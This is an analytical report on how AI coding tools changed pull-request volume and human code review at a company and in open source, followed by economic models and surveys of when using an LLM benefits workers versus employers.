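Members of software teams check one another's work every day, unlike the people in most of those experiments. The teams' tools record who reviewed each change, when, and what the reviewer wrote.

A pull request (PR) shows the lines a programmer wants to add or remove, with a description. Automatic tests usually run on it. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the change and comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises the code, and the reviewers approve the change for merging, reject it or wait for another version. Teams review code to find defects and to spread knowledge of the program, so that more than one person understands each part (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

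### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial AI tools and set no limit on their use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 PRs and 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

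To estimate how AI affected output, they compared each developer's monthly PRs before and after that developer started using AI. Developers started in different months, so colleagues whose AI use did not change in a given month show how output was changing for other reasons. Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 26 after starting, a 30% rise, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a 10% rise. The estimated gain from AI is then about 18% (1.30 / 1.10). Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. The estimate would be misleading if developers changed other habits in the same month as they adopted AI. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible but doesn't rule out such changes.

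Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it came from AI.

The number of PRs grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, in which a person wrote a comment, fell from 39% of PRs to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approved without commenting, stayed at about 50%. The share of PRs with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

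Because the total grew so much, falling shares can hide rising numbers. For every 100 PRs before the increase, the figures imply roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With only a silent human approval | 50 | about 150 |

People commented on two-thirds more PRs than before, or about 11% more per reviewer. Most of the extra PRs were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. This is close to what Gan's formula predicts under a capacity limit. If each reviewer has the same time as before and twice as many items, the share they can check properly halves, from 39% to about 20%. The median PR also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each PR probably took longer to read.

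However, the same numbers would appear if reviewers had spare time but no reason to spend it on reviewing. The median reviewer commented on only about three PRs a month, both before and after the increase. The average developer was writing 44 PRs a month by then, so it is hard to believe that most reviewers had no time to review a fourth. A small number of people reviewed far more than the rest, and they are the most likely to have run out of time.

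Delays are clearer evidence of a shortage of reviewer capacity. At the worst point in 2025, a tenth of merged PRs took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. Among those with a substantive review, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours. The overall figure then fell, but the figure for substantively reviewed PRs was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company let more PRs bypass careful review, and late in the period it introduced AI review with automatic approval.

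These review trends are weaker evidence than the estimate of output. Automated review reached all developers at about the same time, so He and colleagues have no comparison group and can't say whether the target, the tools or something else caused the change in review.

### What reverts miss

A revert is a PR that undoes an earlier one. If careless review had let many more bad changes through, reverts should have risen as a share of all PRs, but their share fell slightly. He and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

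But teams revert a change only if somebody notices the problem, connects it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best fix. A count of reverts therefore leaves out faults that a team repairs with a new PR, security weaknesses that nobody notices for years, and code that works today but is so hard to follow that the next change takes twice as long. Having fewer careful readers might even lead to fewer reverts, because fewer people would notice problems.

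The share of PRs that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. By the model's estimates, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer are 1.4 times their earlier level and all PRs are 1.8 times theirs, so the revert share is 22% lower even though there are more reverts. PRs that fix bugs grew even more, to 2.6 times their earlier level. Some may have fixed old bugs that nobody had time for, and others may have fixed new AI-written code, but the researchers lacked the issue records to tell which. They did find that after an AI-written PR was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the next two weeks than a new feature.

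Counting the changes that introduced bugs avoids some of these problems. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) did this for 2,275 merged PRs from AI agents and 2,275 from people, all in popular open-source Python projects. The agents' PRs were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. Developers mainly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, so the result may not hold for harder ones. The count also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

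### Figures from companies that sell tools

Companies that sell software to engineering teams report much worse results. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses data from 22,000 developers whose employers use Faros' platform. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Faros sells tools for tracking AI-written code, AI spending and engineering results, and presents them as a way to manage the risks the report describes.

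Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time a PR spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the average time roughly tripled. PRs merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and production incidents per PR rose by 242.7%. The review times come from systems that track each task's stage, so they probably include a good deal of waiting as well as reading. He and colleagues also found delays, but Faros's comparison has no control group, and Faros published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use.

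Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If incidents per PR more than tripled, the number of PRs should have fallen by about half, yet Faros reports 16.2% more merged PRs per developer. Perhaps the figures come from different groups of teams. Faros also gives no base rate for the 31.3% rise in unreviewed PRs and doesn't make clear whether their number or their share rose. If it was the number per developer, the share rose by only about 13%, because merged PRs per developer increased too.

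Vendors' figures can change when others repeat them. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says Faros found a defect rate "up from 9% to 54%". Both figures are actually increases in bugs per developer, 9% in Faros's previous report and 54% in its new one. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, found about 1.7 times as many issues in PRs written with AI as in human ones. Osmani warns that both companies sell into this market.

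In Lines' *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that AI-assisted PRs merge at less than half the rate of human ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-assisted and human PRs merged at the same rate when the researchers compared PRs by the same author, from the same month and of similar size. In open source, the rate depends heavily on the tool. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects merged 82.6% of PRs from OpenAI's Codex but only 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot, so an average reflects the mix of tools in the sample as much as it reflects AI in general.

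### What reviewers report

Activity records can't show whether a reviewer wanted to read more carefully, but Newman and colleagues asked reviewers directly. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there and got 2,590 usable responses. For each problem, the table gives the share of respondents who said it had grown or shrunk since AI-assisted coding began, and the limit it seems to fit.

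| Problem | Grown | Shrunk | Limit it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRs that are too large | 60% | 13% | Capacity: time |
| Difficulty keeping up with volume and pace | 56% | 22% | Capacity: time |
| Authors who can't explain their change | 49% | 26% | Capacity for the reviewer, incentive for the author |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | Mostly capacity |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | Mostly incentive |

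The fourth row is some of the best evidence for a capacity limit. People who review less thoroughly than they wanted to already have a reason to check, so something else is limiting them. But they may have chosen to spend the time on work their manager values more, and one interviewee described colleagues who keep asking "When do I do my own work?"

Some interviewees felt pressure to hurry because of the volume of work and because colleagues were waiting. One said of PR authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another had to merge three PRs a week, and some thought that such numbers counted for more in performance reviews. A third said that leaders expect AI to finish a job in 40 minutes and don't allow time for reviewing it. Employees in that position are rewarded for writing code, and reviewing takes time away from that work, so their incentives limit how much they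 review even if the day is also too short.

When an author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for as well as whether it works. Several interviewees described authors who passed review comments to an AI and sent back its answers. The reviewer lacks information, which is a capacity limit, but the author could often supply it with little effort by reading the code before submitting it. Authors have little reason to do so if they get credit for the merged PR and the reviewer has to work out the explanation.

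*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 reviewers from 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% had more PRs to review than before AI-written ones became common, and many postponed or skipped AI-written PRs. As reasons for doing so, 64.9% chose a vague, generic description and 51.0% chose missing tests. Reviewers also trusted AI-written changes less. If the automatic tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a human's reorganisation of existing code without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. The survey always asked about the AI version second and mentioned human explanation only in that question, which may have widened the gap. A developer in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, described a rule that reviewers won't look at a PR of 500 lines or more.

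Fatigue can limit both people's ability to review code and their motivation to do it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% agreed that review drains them more than it used to and 24% disagreed, while 53% had less patience and focus for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation. The researchers used an LLM to sort the claims in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory of cause and effect from them. In this theory, a heavier load makes reviews shallower both directly and by wearing down the reviewer's motivation. Reviewers then learn less about the program from shallow reviews, so they are worse at the next review. The theory summarises what practitioners believe and still needs testing. If it is right, an overload that starts as a shortage of time can leave people less willing and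 less able to check, even after the volume falls.

Reviewers reported some improvements. In the survey, 47% said PR descriptions lacked context less often than before, while 20% said more often. On balance, respondents also said that PR authors left comments unaddressed less often. The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents, perhaps because they had heavier review loads.

Of all respondents, 82% had personally used AI to review code. Most who had an opinion said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up. This is probably because people with too much to review turn to AI for help, as one interviewee who built a review tool described doing. It is unclear from the survey how they would have coped without AI, but the results suggest that faster reviewing has not been enough to offset the growth in volume.

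Newman and colleagues also asked which measures respondents had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. A measure that few people have seen can't get many votes, so as a rough guide, the last column shows the votes divided by the number who had seen it.

| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Votes as a share of those who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own PR first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
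| Authors explain their intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| PRs must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block very large PRs | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

If reviewers only lacked time, the last measure should have done better. Reviewers preferred measures that make each PR easier to check, mostly by asking the author to do more. Such measures ease the limit on reviewers' capacity, but they work only if authors have a reason to follow them. The preferences are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether reviewers caught more errors as a result.

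### Open source moved partly the other way

Agarwal and colleagues tracked the share of merged PRs in open-source projects that no person had reviewed. For PRs written by AI agents, that share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human PRs. Human review of AI-written code therefore became more common in open source, while overall human review coverage was falling at the company with the target.

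In the same data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent PRs. The comparable figure for human PRs was 21.5%. Agent PRs get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, half of the Codex PRs that reached a decision did so in under an hour. This could be because many developers were asking for a change, looking it over and merging it themselves.

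*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives a much lower figure for human involvement. In projects with both human and agent PRs, 71% of agent PRs had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% of those, and people alone reviewed 8.1%. People therefore took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent PRs. This figure includes PRs that were never merged, and project maintainers may read a change without leaving a record. About a quarter of human comments on agent PRs were instructions to an agent, compared with fewer than 2% on human PRs.

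Permission to merge also affects how much review a change gets. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human fixes for slow software in five projects. When someone other than the author had approved a PR, 95% of agent PRs and 96% of human PRs were merged. Without such approval, 61% of human PRs were still merged, mostly by their authors, compared with 12% of agent PRs. At the data-software project Airbyte, other people approved 17 of 162 human PRs, yet 152 were merged. People there who could merge their own work therefore often skipped independent approval, and AI is not the reason.

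Even if more PRs get a human review, the reviews may not be more careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten PRs from AI agents during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Inline comments fell by 22%, to 0.79 per review, between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approval of human-written PRs in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

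Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, they were overworked, or they had fallen into the habit of approving. They favour habit combined with overwork, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weak evidence, since better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The longer wait suggests a growing queue, which a capacity limit would cause, but it may also mean that reviewers left agents' PRs until last.

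Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues found, but both can be true. Yu and colleagues measured how people reviewed the PRs they looked at, mostly before mid-2025. The rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues report came later, and a glance counts toward coverage as much as a close reading does.

Differences in incentives may explain why coverage rose in open source. Maintainers bear the consequences of what they merge and usually have no quota to meet. When short of time, they can leave a stranger's PR waiting or reject it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects; 74% of those policies required human involvement. They also cite evidence that projects now merge fewer PRs from one-time contributors than they otherwise would have. A shortage of reviewers in open source may therefore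 lead to work being rejected or left waiting, as it does in biology, whereas a company with a target for merged PRs has a reason to let the work through.

### Why the company did not add reviewers

Osmani argues that nobody chose to let code merge unread, and that reviewers couldn't keep up. The company that He and colleagues studied, however, chose to approve some PRs automatically. They do not report why it did this instead of assigning more people to review, but their data rule out some explanations and make others more plausible.

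The company gained reviewers about as fast as it gained developers, but each developer produced about twice as many PRs. Total PRs grew by a factor of 3.1 and PRs per active developer by a factor of 2.1, so the number of active developers must have grown by a factor of about 1.5, the same as the number of reviewers.

Good reviewers are hard to add quickly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that familiarity with the code is among the strongest predictors of how many defects a reviewer finds. New employees need time to gain that familiarity, and the company's code was spreading across more repositories (separate collections of code), from about 500 in 2024 to over 1,000 in 2026. For the first months after the surge began, the company could not have hired many more people who knew the code well, whatever its budget.

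A lack of money is a less convincing explanation. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That month the average developer wrote 44 PRs, and nobody wrote a comment on about 35 of them. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and an engineer's hour costs $100, reviewing those 35 properly would take just under nine hours and cost about $875, roughly the same as the spending on Claude Code. The time and hourly cost are only illustrative, and some approvals without comments were surely careful. Still, a company that spent this much on writing code could probably have afforded to check much more of it.

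The existing developers could also have written less and reviewed more, but the target didn't reward them for doing so. Reviewing a colleague's PR could raise only the colleague's count, and a silent approval raised it as much as a careful review. Still, the target's direct effect seems to have been small, since output rose by only about 10% after the announcement, apart from the gains that came with using AI. If developers weren't straining to meet the target, it probably wasn't the main thing keeping them from reviewing. It may have mattered more to managers, who had publicly promised to double the number of merged PRs and had made no such promise about review.

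Another reason not to add reviewers, according to Faros, is that doing so treats a symptom. Faros argues that the code should reach reviewers in better condition, and the reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues largely agree. The company may also have judged correctly that more human review wasn't worthwhile, given that AI was reviewing most PRs and reverts had not increased. Nobody outside the company can tell without data on outages, security problems or the effort of later changes.

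A capacity limit better explains what happened to the busiest reviewers, whose load doubled while their hours were limited, but the evidence points more towards incentives for the company as a whole. The company decided how many people reviewed code, how they divided their time and what to count, and it counted only merged PRs. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output. If a company did so without adding staff or hours, it would learn how much more its developers could have been checking.

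## When using an LLM stops paying for the worker

Developers at the company with the pull-request target merged more code once they used AI, which benefits the company but not necessarily the developers. On a single task, a worker benefits from using an LLM if the effort it saves matters more to them than the extra errors it causes. Having the option does no harm if the worker knows how reliable the LLM is, because they can decline to use it. But over a whole job, the option can leave workers worse off, because employers may respond by raising workloads or changing how they pay, and colleagues may think less of people who use AI.

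### One task done three ways

Huang and colleagues compare working by hand, pure delegation and verified delegation. They give the worker and the institution a utility each, which is a number for how well off a choice leaves them:

worker's utility = b_W × p − ℓ_W × (1 − p) − effort

institution's utility = b_I × p − ℓ_I × (1 − p) − ξ × effort

Here p is the chance that the task ends up right, b is the benefit of success, ℓ is the loss from failure, and ξ is the share of the worker's effort that the institution bears, for example through pay. In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, so the worker's stakes are 14. The institution gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, so its stakes are 26. It bears 30% of the worker's effort (ξ = 0.3). As before, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%.

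Doing the task by hand takes an effort of 5 × (1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. With β at 0.5, that comes to 2.5. Getting an answer from the AI takes no effort. Checking it takes an effort s, between 0 and 1, and catches a share of the AI's errors:

share caught = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs)

The new symbol, α, is the worker's skill at checking, which also ranges from 0 to 1. At full effort, a worker with an α of 1 catches two-thirds of the errors, and one with an α of 0.1 catches a sixth. Redoing a task after catching an error takes the full 2.5.

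| Way of working | Chance of a right result | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Pure delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Verified delegation, α = 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is poor at checking does best by delegating to the LLM without checking its output. This saves the worker 2.5 in effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, so the worker is 1.1 better off. The institution loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 from the extra errors and recovers only 0.75 from the saved effort, so it is 1.85 worse off.

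A worker with an α of 1 puts an effort of about 0.68 into checking and catches 58% of the AI's errors. Both the worker and the institution are then better off than if the worker did the task by hand or delegated it entirely. The same AI can therefore be good or bad for the institution, depending on who uses it. Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make such differences visible, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of its size.

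### When a check is worth the effort

A worker begins to check when the first bit of effort brings in more than it takes. A small effort s catches roughly 2αs of the AI's errors. There is an error to catch only when the AI is wrong, and catching it is worth the expected gain from redoing the task minus the effort of redoing it. Checking therefore pays if

2α × (1 − p_AI) × (p_H × stakes − effort of redoing) > 1

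where p_AI and p_H are the success rates of the AI and the worker. With the default values, the left side is 2α × 0.35 × (0.75 × 14 − 2.5), or 5.6α, so α has to be above about 0.18. Someone exactly at that threshold could catch about 26% of the AI's errors by trying as hard as possible. Anyone less skilled does not check at all.

Skill and reward multiply here too. The threshold rises to 0.52 if the worker's stakes fall by half, from 14 to 7, and drops to 0.11 if they rise by half, to 21.

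A worker who does check may still not check enough for the institution. With an α of 0.3, the worker puts in an effort of about 0.5, catches 23% of the errors and gets 3.2. The institution gets 6.25, which is more than under pure delegation but less than the 6.75 it would get if the worker did the task by hand. The institution gains from the worker's use of AI only when α is above about 0.37.

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the left side of the condition falls to 0.8α and the threshold rises to 1.25. That is above the top of the skill scale, so even the most skilled worker stops checking. This is mostly good, because pure delegation now gives the worker 7.3 and the institution 12.7, far more than either gets when the worker does the task by hand. The institution would gain about 0.34 more if its best checkers kept checking, but each of them would be 0.51 worse off, so the gain would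 not cover the pay needed to compensate them.

Smaller improvements in AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose a worker is poor at checking but fast at the task itself, with a β of 0.8, so that doing it by hand takes an effort of only 1. Working by hand gives the worker 3.5 and the institution 7.2. If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating would give the worker only 3.1, so the worker keeps doing the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives the worker 3.8, so the worker switches, and the institution's payoff drops to 6.2. It returns to 7.2 only when the AI is right about 74% of the time.

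The worker, too, can lose if they overrate the AI. If the fast worker believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, the worker delegates expecting 3.8 but gets 3.1, and the institution gets 4.9 instead of 7.2.

Huang and colleagues also applied the model to a clinician who had diagnosed the same 38 cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 and spent about a third less time on each case. The model implies that this clinician would do better without AI. A difference of two cases is too small to support that on its own, and Huang and colleagues had to infer the clinician's stakes by assuming that the clinician was already checking the optimal amount.

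### How a better tool can lead to a worse job

The single-task model holds the worker's rewards fixed. Fahn and colleagues ask what happens when the employer changes those rewards in response to AI. In their model, a worker chooses between high and low effort. High effort always produces good output, and low effort only sometimes does. The employer sees the output but not the effort, and cannot fine the worker for bad output.

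Suppose good output is worth 100 to the firm, and that high effort always produces it while low effort does so 70% of the time. High effort costs the worker 20 and low effort 12, and the worker would get 0 by leaving. If the firm pays only for good output, Wu and Sundararajan's bonus formula gives the smallest wage that makes high effort worthwhile as (20 − 12) / (1 − 0.7) = 26.7. The firm keeps 73.3, and the worker is left with 6.7 after effort. If the firm instead accepted low effort and paid a flat wage of 12, it would keep 70 − 12 = 58, so it prefers to pay for high effort.

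AI now lowers the cost of high effort from 20 to 18 and the cost of low effort from 12 to 4. Both kinds of work have become easier, but the gap between their costs has grown from 8 to 14, so the wage needed for high effort rises to 14 / 0.3 = 46.7.

| | Before AI, high effort | With AI, high effort | With AI, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 26.7 | 46.7 | 4 |
| Firm's profit | 73.3 | 53.3 | 66 |
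| Worker's pay minus effort | 6.7 | 28.7 | 0 |

The firm can no longer profitably pay for careful work, so it switches to the low-effort job. This leaves the worker 6.7 worse off. The firm is 7.3 worse off, because it loses 30 in expected output and saves only 22.7 in wages. Together they lose 14, even though AI has made every kind of work easier. Jobs in which the employer no longer pays for checks replace those that Fahn and colleagues describe as built on judgement, verification and responsibility for quality.

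Even on these terms, a worker has a reason to adopt AI. If the old wage of 26.7 stayed in place, the worker could use AI, drop to low effort and end up with 14.7 on average instead of 6.7, while the firm's profit would fall to 51.3. The worker therefore gains from using AI until the firm responds to that gain by changing the contract. Fahn and colleagues point out that employers struggle to prevent workers from using AI, since people can draft with a chatbot without anyone noticing.

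The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI helps more with passable work than with careful work. Fahn and colleagues support this assumption indirectly, with studies in which AI helped weaker performers most. If AI cut the cost of high effort to 14 instead of 18, perhaps because it also made checking easier, the wage for high effort would be 33.3. The firm would keep the high-effort job, and the worker would have 19.3 after subtracting that cost, almost three times as much as before AI.

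Whether the worker gains from AI also depends on their outside option, meaning how well they could do elsewhere. If that option is good, the firm has to pay more even for low effort, which makes the low-effort job less attractive to the firm. In this example, the firm keeps the high-effort job if the outside option is worth more than about 12.7. A worker with an outside option of 13 would gain from AI, while one with an outside option of 12 would get a low-effort job and gain nothing.

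Danish pay records show no sign of such a shift up to the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked those records to a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots affect strongly, such as accounting, journalism and software development. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. Two years after its release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction.

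This is evidence against both a rapid move to low-wage jobs and a large gain in pay. Two years may be too short for firms to redesign jobs. Denmark also has generous unemployment benefits, which in Fahn and colleagues' model help preserve the high-effort jobs. A country with less generous benefits would be a better place to look for a move to low-wage jobs.

### What cancels the worker's gain

In Huang and colleagues' example, a worker who delegates without checking gains 1.1 per task, saving 2.5 in effort and losing 1.4 through errors. Several things can cancel this gain, and we can use the same values to calculate how large each would have to be.

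| What happens | When the worker's gain disappears |
|---|---|
| The employer fills the saved time with unpaid extra work | The extra work takes up more than 44% of the effort saved |
| The employer blames the worker more for the AI's errors than for the worker's own | The loss from an AI error rises from 6 to just over 9 |
| The worker has to make a check that finds nothing | The check takes more than 44% of the effort of doing the task |
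| Delegating weakens the worker's own skill | The later loss exceeds 1.1 for each task delegated |
| Colleagues think less of the worker for using AI | The damage exceeds 1.1 for each task |

These losses can also add up. A worker who loses a quarter of the saved effort to extra work loses about 0.6, and any further loss above 0.5 would leave the worker worse off than without the AI.

### Who keeps the time saved

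Most Danish chatbot users put at least some of the time they save back into work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% said they used that time for other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had made faster. Fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks or more leisure. People could give more than one answer, and the figures are shares of users, not of the hours saved.

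Some of the extra work comes from AI itself. Among users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12% reported new workloads because of them. Entirely new tasks were about twice as common in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them or trained people to use them. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved reviewing the quality of its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. AI also created work for people who had never used a chatbot, including one in ten of the teachers in that group, who mostly had to monitor or respond to their students' use of AI.

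Little of the benefit had reached workers as pay. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3% to 7% of the productivity gains turned into higher earnings, according to the press report *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for people who used chatbots and moved to a new occupation than for other employed workers. But there were too few of these people to raise the average, and people who change occupations may differ from those who stay.

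Korean workers seem to have kept more of the time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working because of it, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of the users saved almost nothing, while some saved more than a fifth of their time.

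Suh and Oh also asked people how much they now produced, counting their output before AI as 100. If people had used the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most time should have reported the largest increases. The correlation between time saved and increase in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours.

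The two surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. The Danish survey asked people directly what they did with the time they saved, and some may have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks. The Korean conclusion that workers took the time as leisure is based largely on reported output not rising. An employee who spent the saved hour reviewing AI output or sitting in an extra meeting would not report producing more, so that hour could be mistaken for leisure. Self-reports of output are also rough, and 36% of the Korean users said that theirs had fallen.

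Workers keep this kind of leisure only as long as their employer allows it. Suh and Oh expect that turning the saved time into economic growth will require firms to reward higher output instead of time saved. A worker who has been finishing early would then face a higher quota.

Workloads can rise without a formal quota. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Berkeley Haas School of Business followed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. They reported that employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so" (quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken*, 2026). They also described people writing code by hand while an AI wrote another version, or running several AI agents at once. Willison, a programmer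 who quotes this description in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), recognises the pattern and finds it exhausting.

People who take on more work unasked may enjoy it or hope for a promotion, so longer hours don't prove that AI has left them worse off. One company is also limited evidence for a general claim, and the Danish records show no rise in hours. But those records may miss unlogged work, such as answering email in the evening.

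A quota can also push people to delegate work they would otherwise do themselves. Huang and colleagues model this as a limit on the effort a worker can spend per task. The fast worker in the earlier example prefers to do everything by hand, at an effort of 1 per task. If the workload leaves only 0.6 per task on average, that worker has to hand 40% of the tasks to the AI and uses the results as they are, because the worker is poor at checking. The worker's utility per task falls from 3.5 to 3.3 and the institution's from 7.2 to 6.3. The employer may still gain overall because two-thirds more tasks get done in the same time, but a worker on a fixed salary does not.

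### Blame, slow checks and lost skill

How an employer assigns blame matters more than how much blame there is. If the employer becomes stricter about all errors, a worker who cannot check at all would prefer pure delegation until the loss from an error had almost tripled, from 6 to 17, because the stricter rule also makes working by hand riskier. If the employer becomes stricter only about errors that came from an AI, the worker would give up the AI once the loss had risen by half, to about 9. These thresholds come from an example and don't measure how much blame workers really face.

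An employer might reasonably blame a worker more for an error made with AI than for one made without it, because a worker who delegates ought to check the result. This is fair if the worker could have caught the error. If the worker lacked the skill or time to check, the extra blame penalizes using AI, and Woods's double bind applies because the worker is held responsible for output they cannot properly judge.

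Checking takes longer than doing the task mainly for people who are good at the task. In Huang and colleagues' example, a full check requires an effort of 1, which is less than the task requires unless the worker's β is above 0.8. The Korean survey is consistent with this. For every ten years of experience, the time saving was about one percentage point smaller, which is a quarter of the average saving.

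The best-known case also involves experts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. The developers had expected the tools to make them faster, so at least some of them were probably using AI when it slowed them down. METR timed whole tasks, so the slowdown includes time spent writing prompts and waiting for answers as well as checking them.

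That result no longer describes current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up materially. The size of the gain is uncertain. METR (2026) explains in an update on the experiment that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they are probably the ones AI helps most. Some participants also left out tasks they expected AI to speed up.

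In the Korean survey, ten of the 156 tasks that at least 30 people performed still took longer on average with AI. These were mainly physical coordination and dealing with customer complaints. Suh and Oh suggest that people lost time learning to use the tool, writing prompts and fitting AI into existing routines. A worker who notices the loss can avoid it by not using AI for such tasks, unless the employer insists on it.

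Lost skill is harder to notice because the worker still comes out ahead as long as the AI is available. In Huang and colleagues' example, a skilled checker gets 4.0 per task. If that person could no longer spot errors, they would switch to pure delegation and get 3.1, still more than the 2.0 from working by hand. The loss appears when the worker has to do without the AI. If lack of practice had cut their own success rate from 75% to 65%, working by hand would yield only 0.6.

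It may also appear when the worker negotiates pay. Fahn and colleagues treat the outside option as depending on labour-market conditions, but a person's skills presumably affect it too. In the example of the firm, a drop in the outside option from 13 to 12 leads the employer to replace the high-effort job, and the worker's position falls from 28.7 to 12. A small loss of skill could therefore greatly affect a worker close to the threshold.

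The evidence that using AI erodes skill at work is much weaker than the theory. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers said they put less thought into tasks when they used generative AI. Less effort may lead to less skill, but the survey measured only what people said about their effort. The developers' refusal to work without AI is equally ambiguous, since they may have become dependent on it or may simply have disliked wasting time. Fahn and colleagues use "deskilling" to mean that employers redesign jobs to require less judgement, whether or not the workers have lost any.

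### What colleagues think of AI users

Many people expect others to judge them for using AI, and experiments suggest they are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, in which people who used AI at work expected and received worse evaluations. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked engineers to review identical code with different descriptions of how it was written. Reviewers who thought the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

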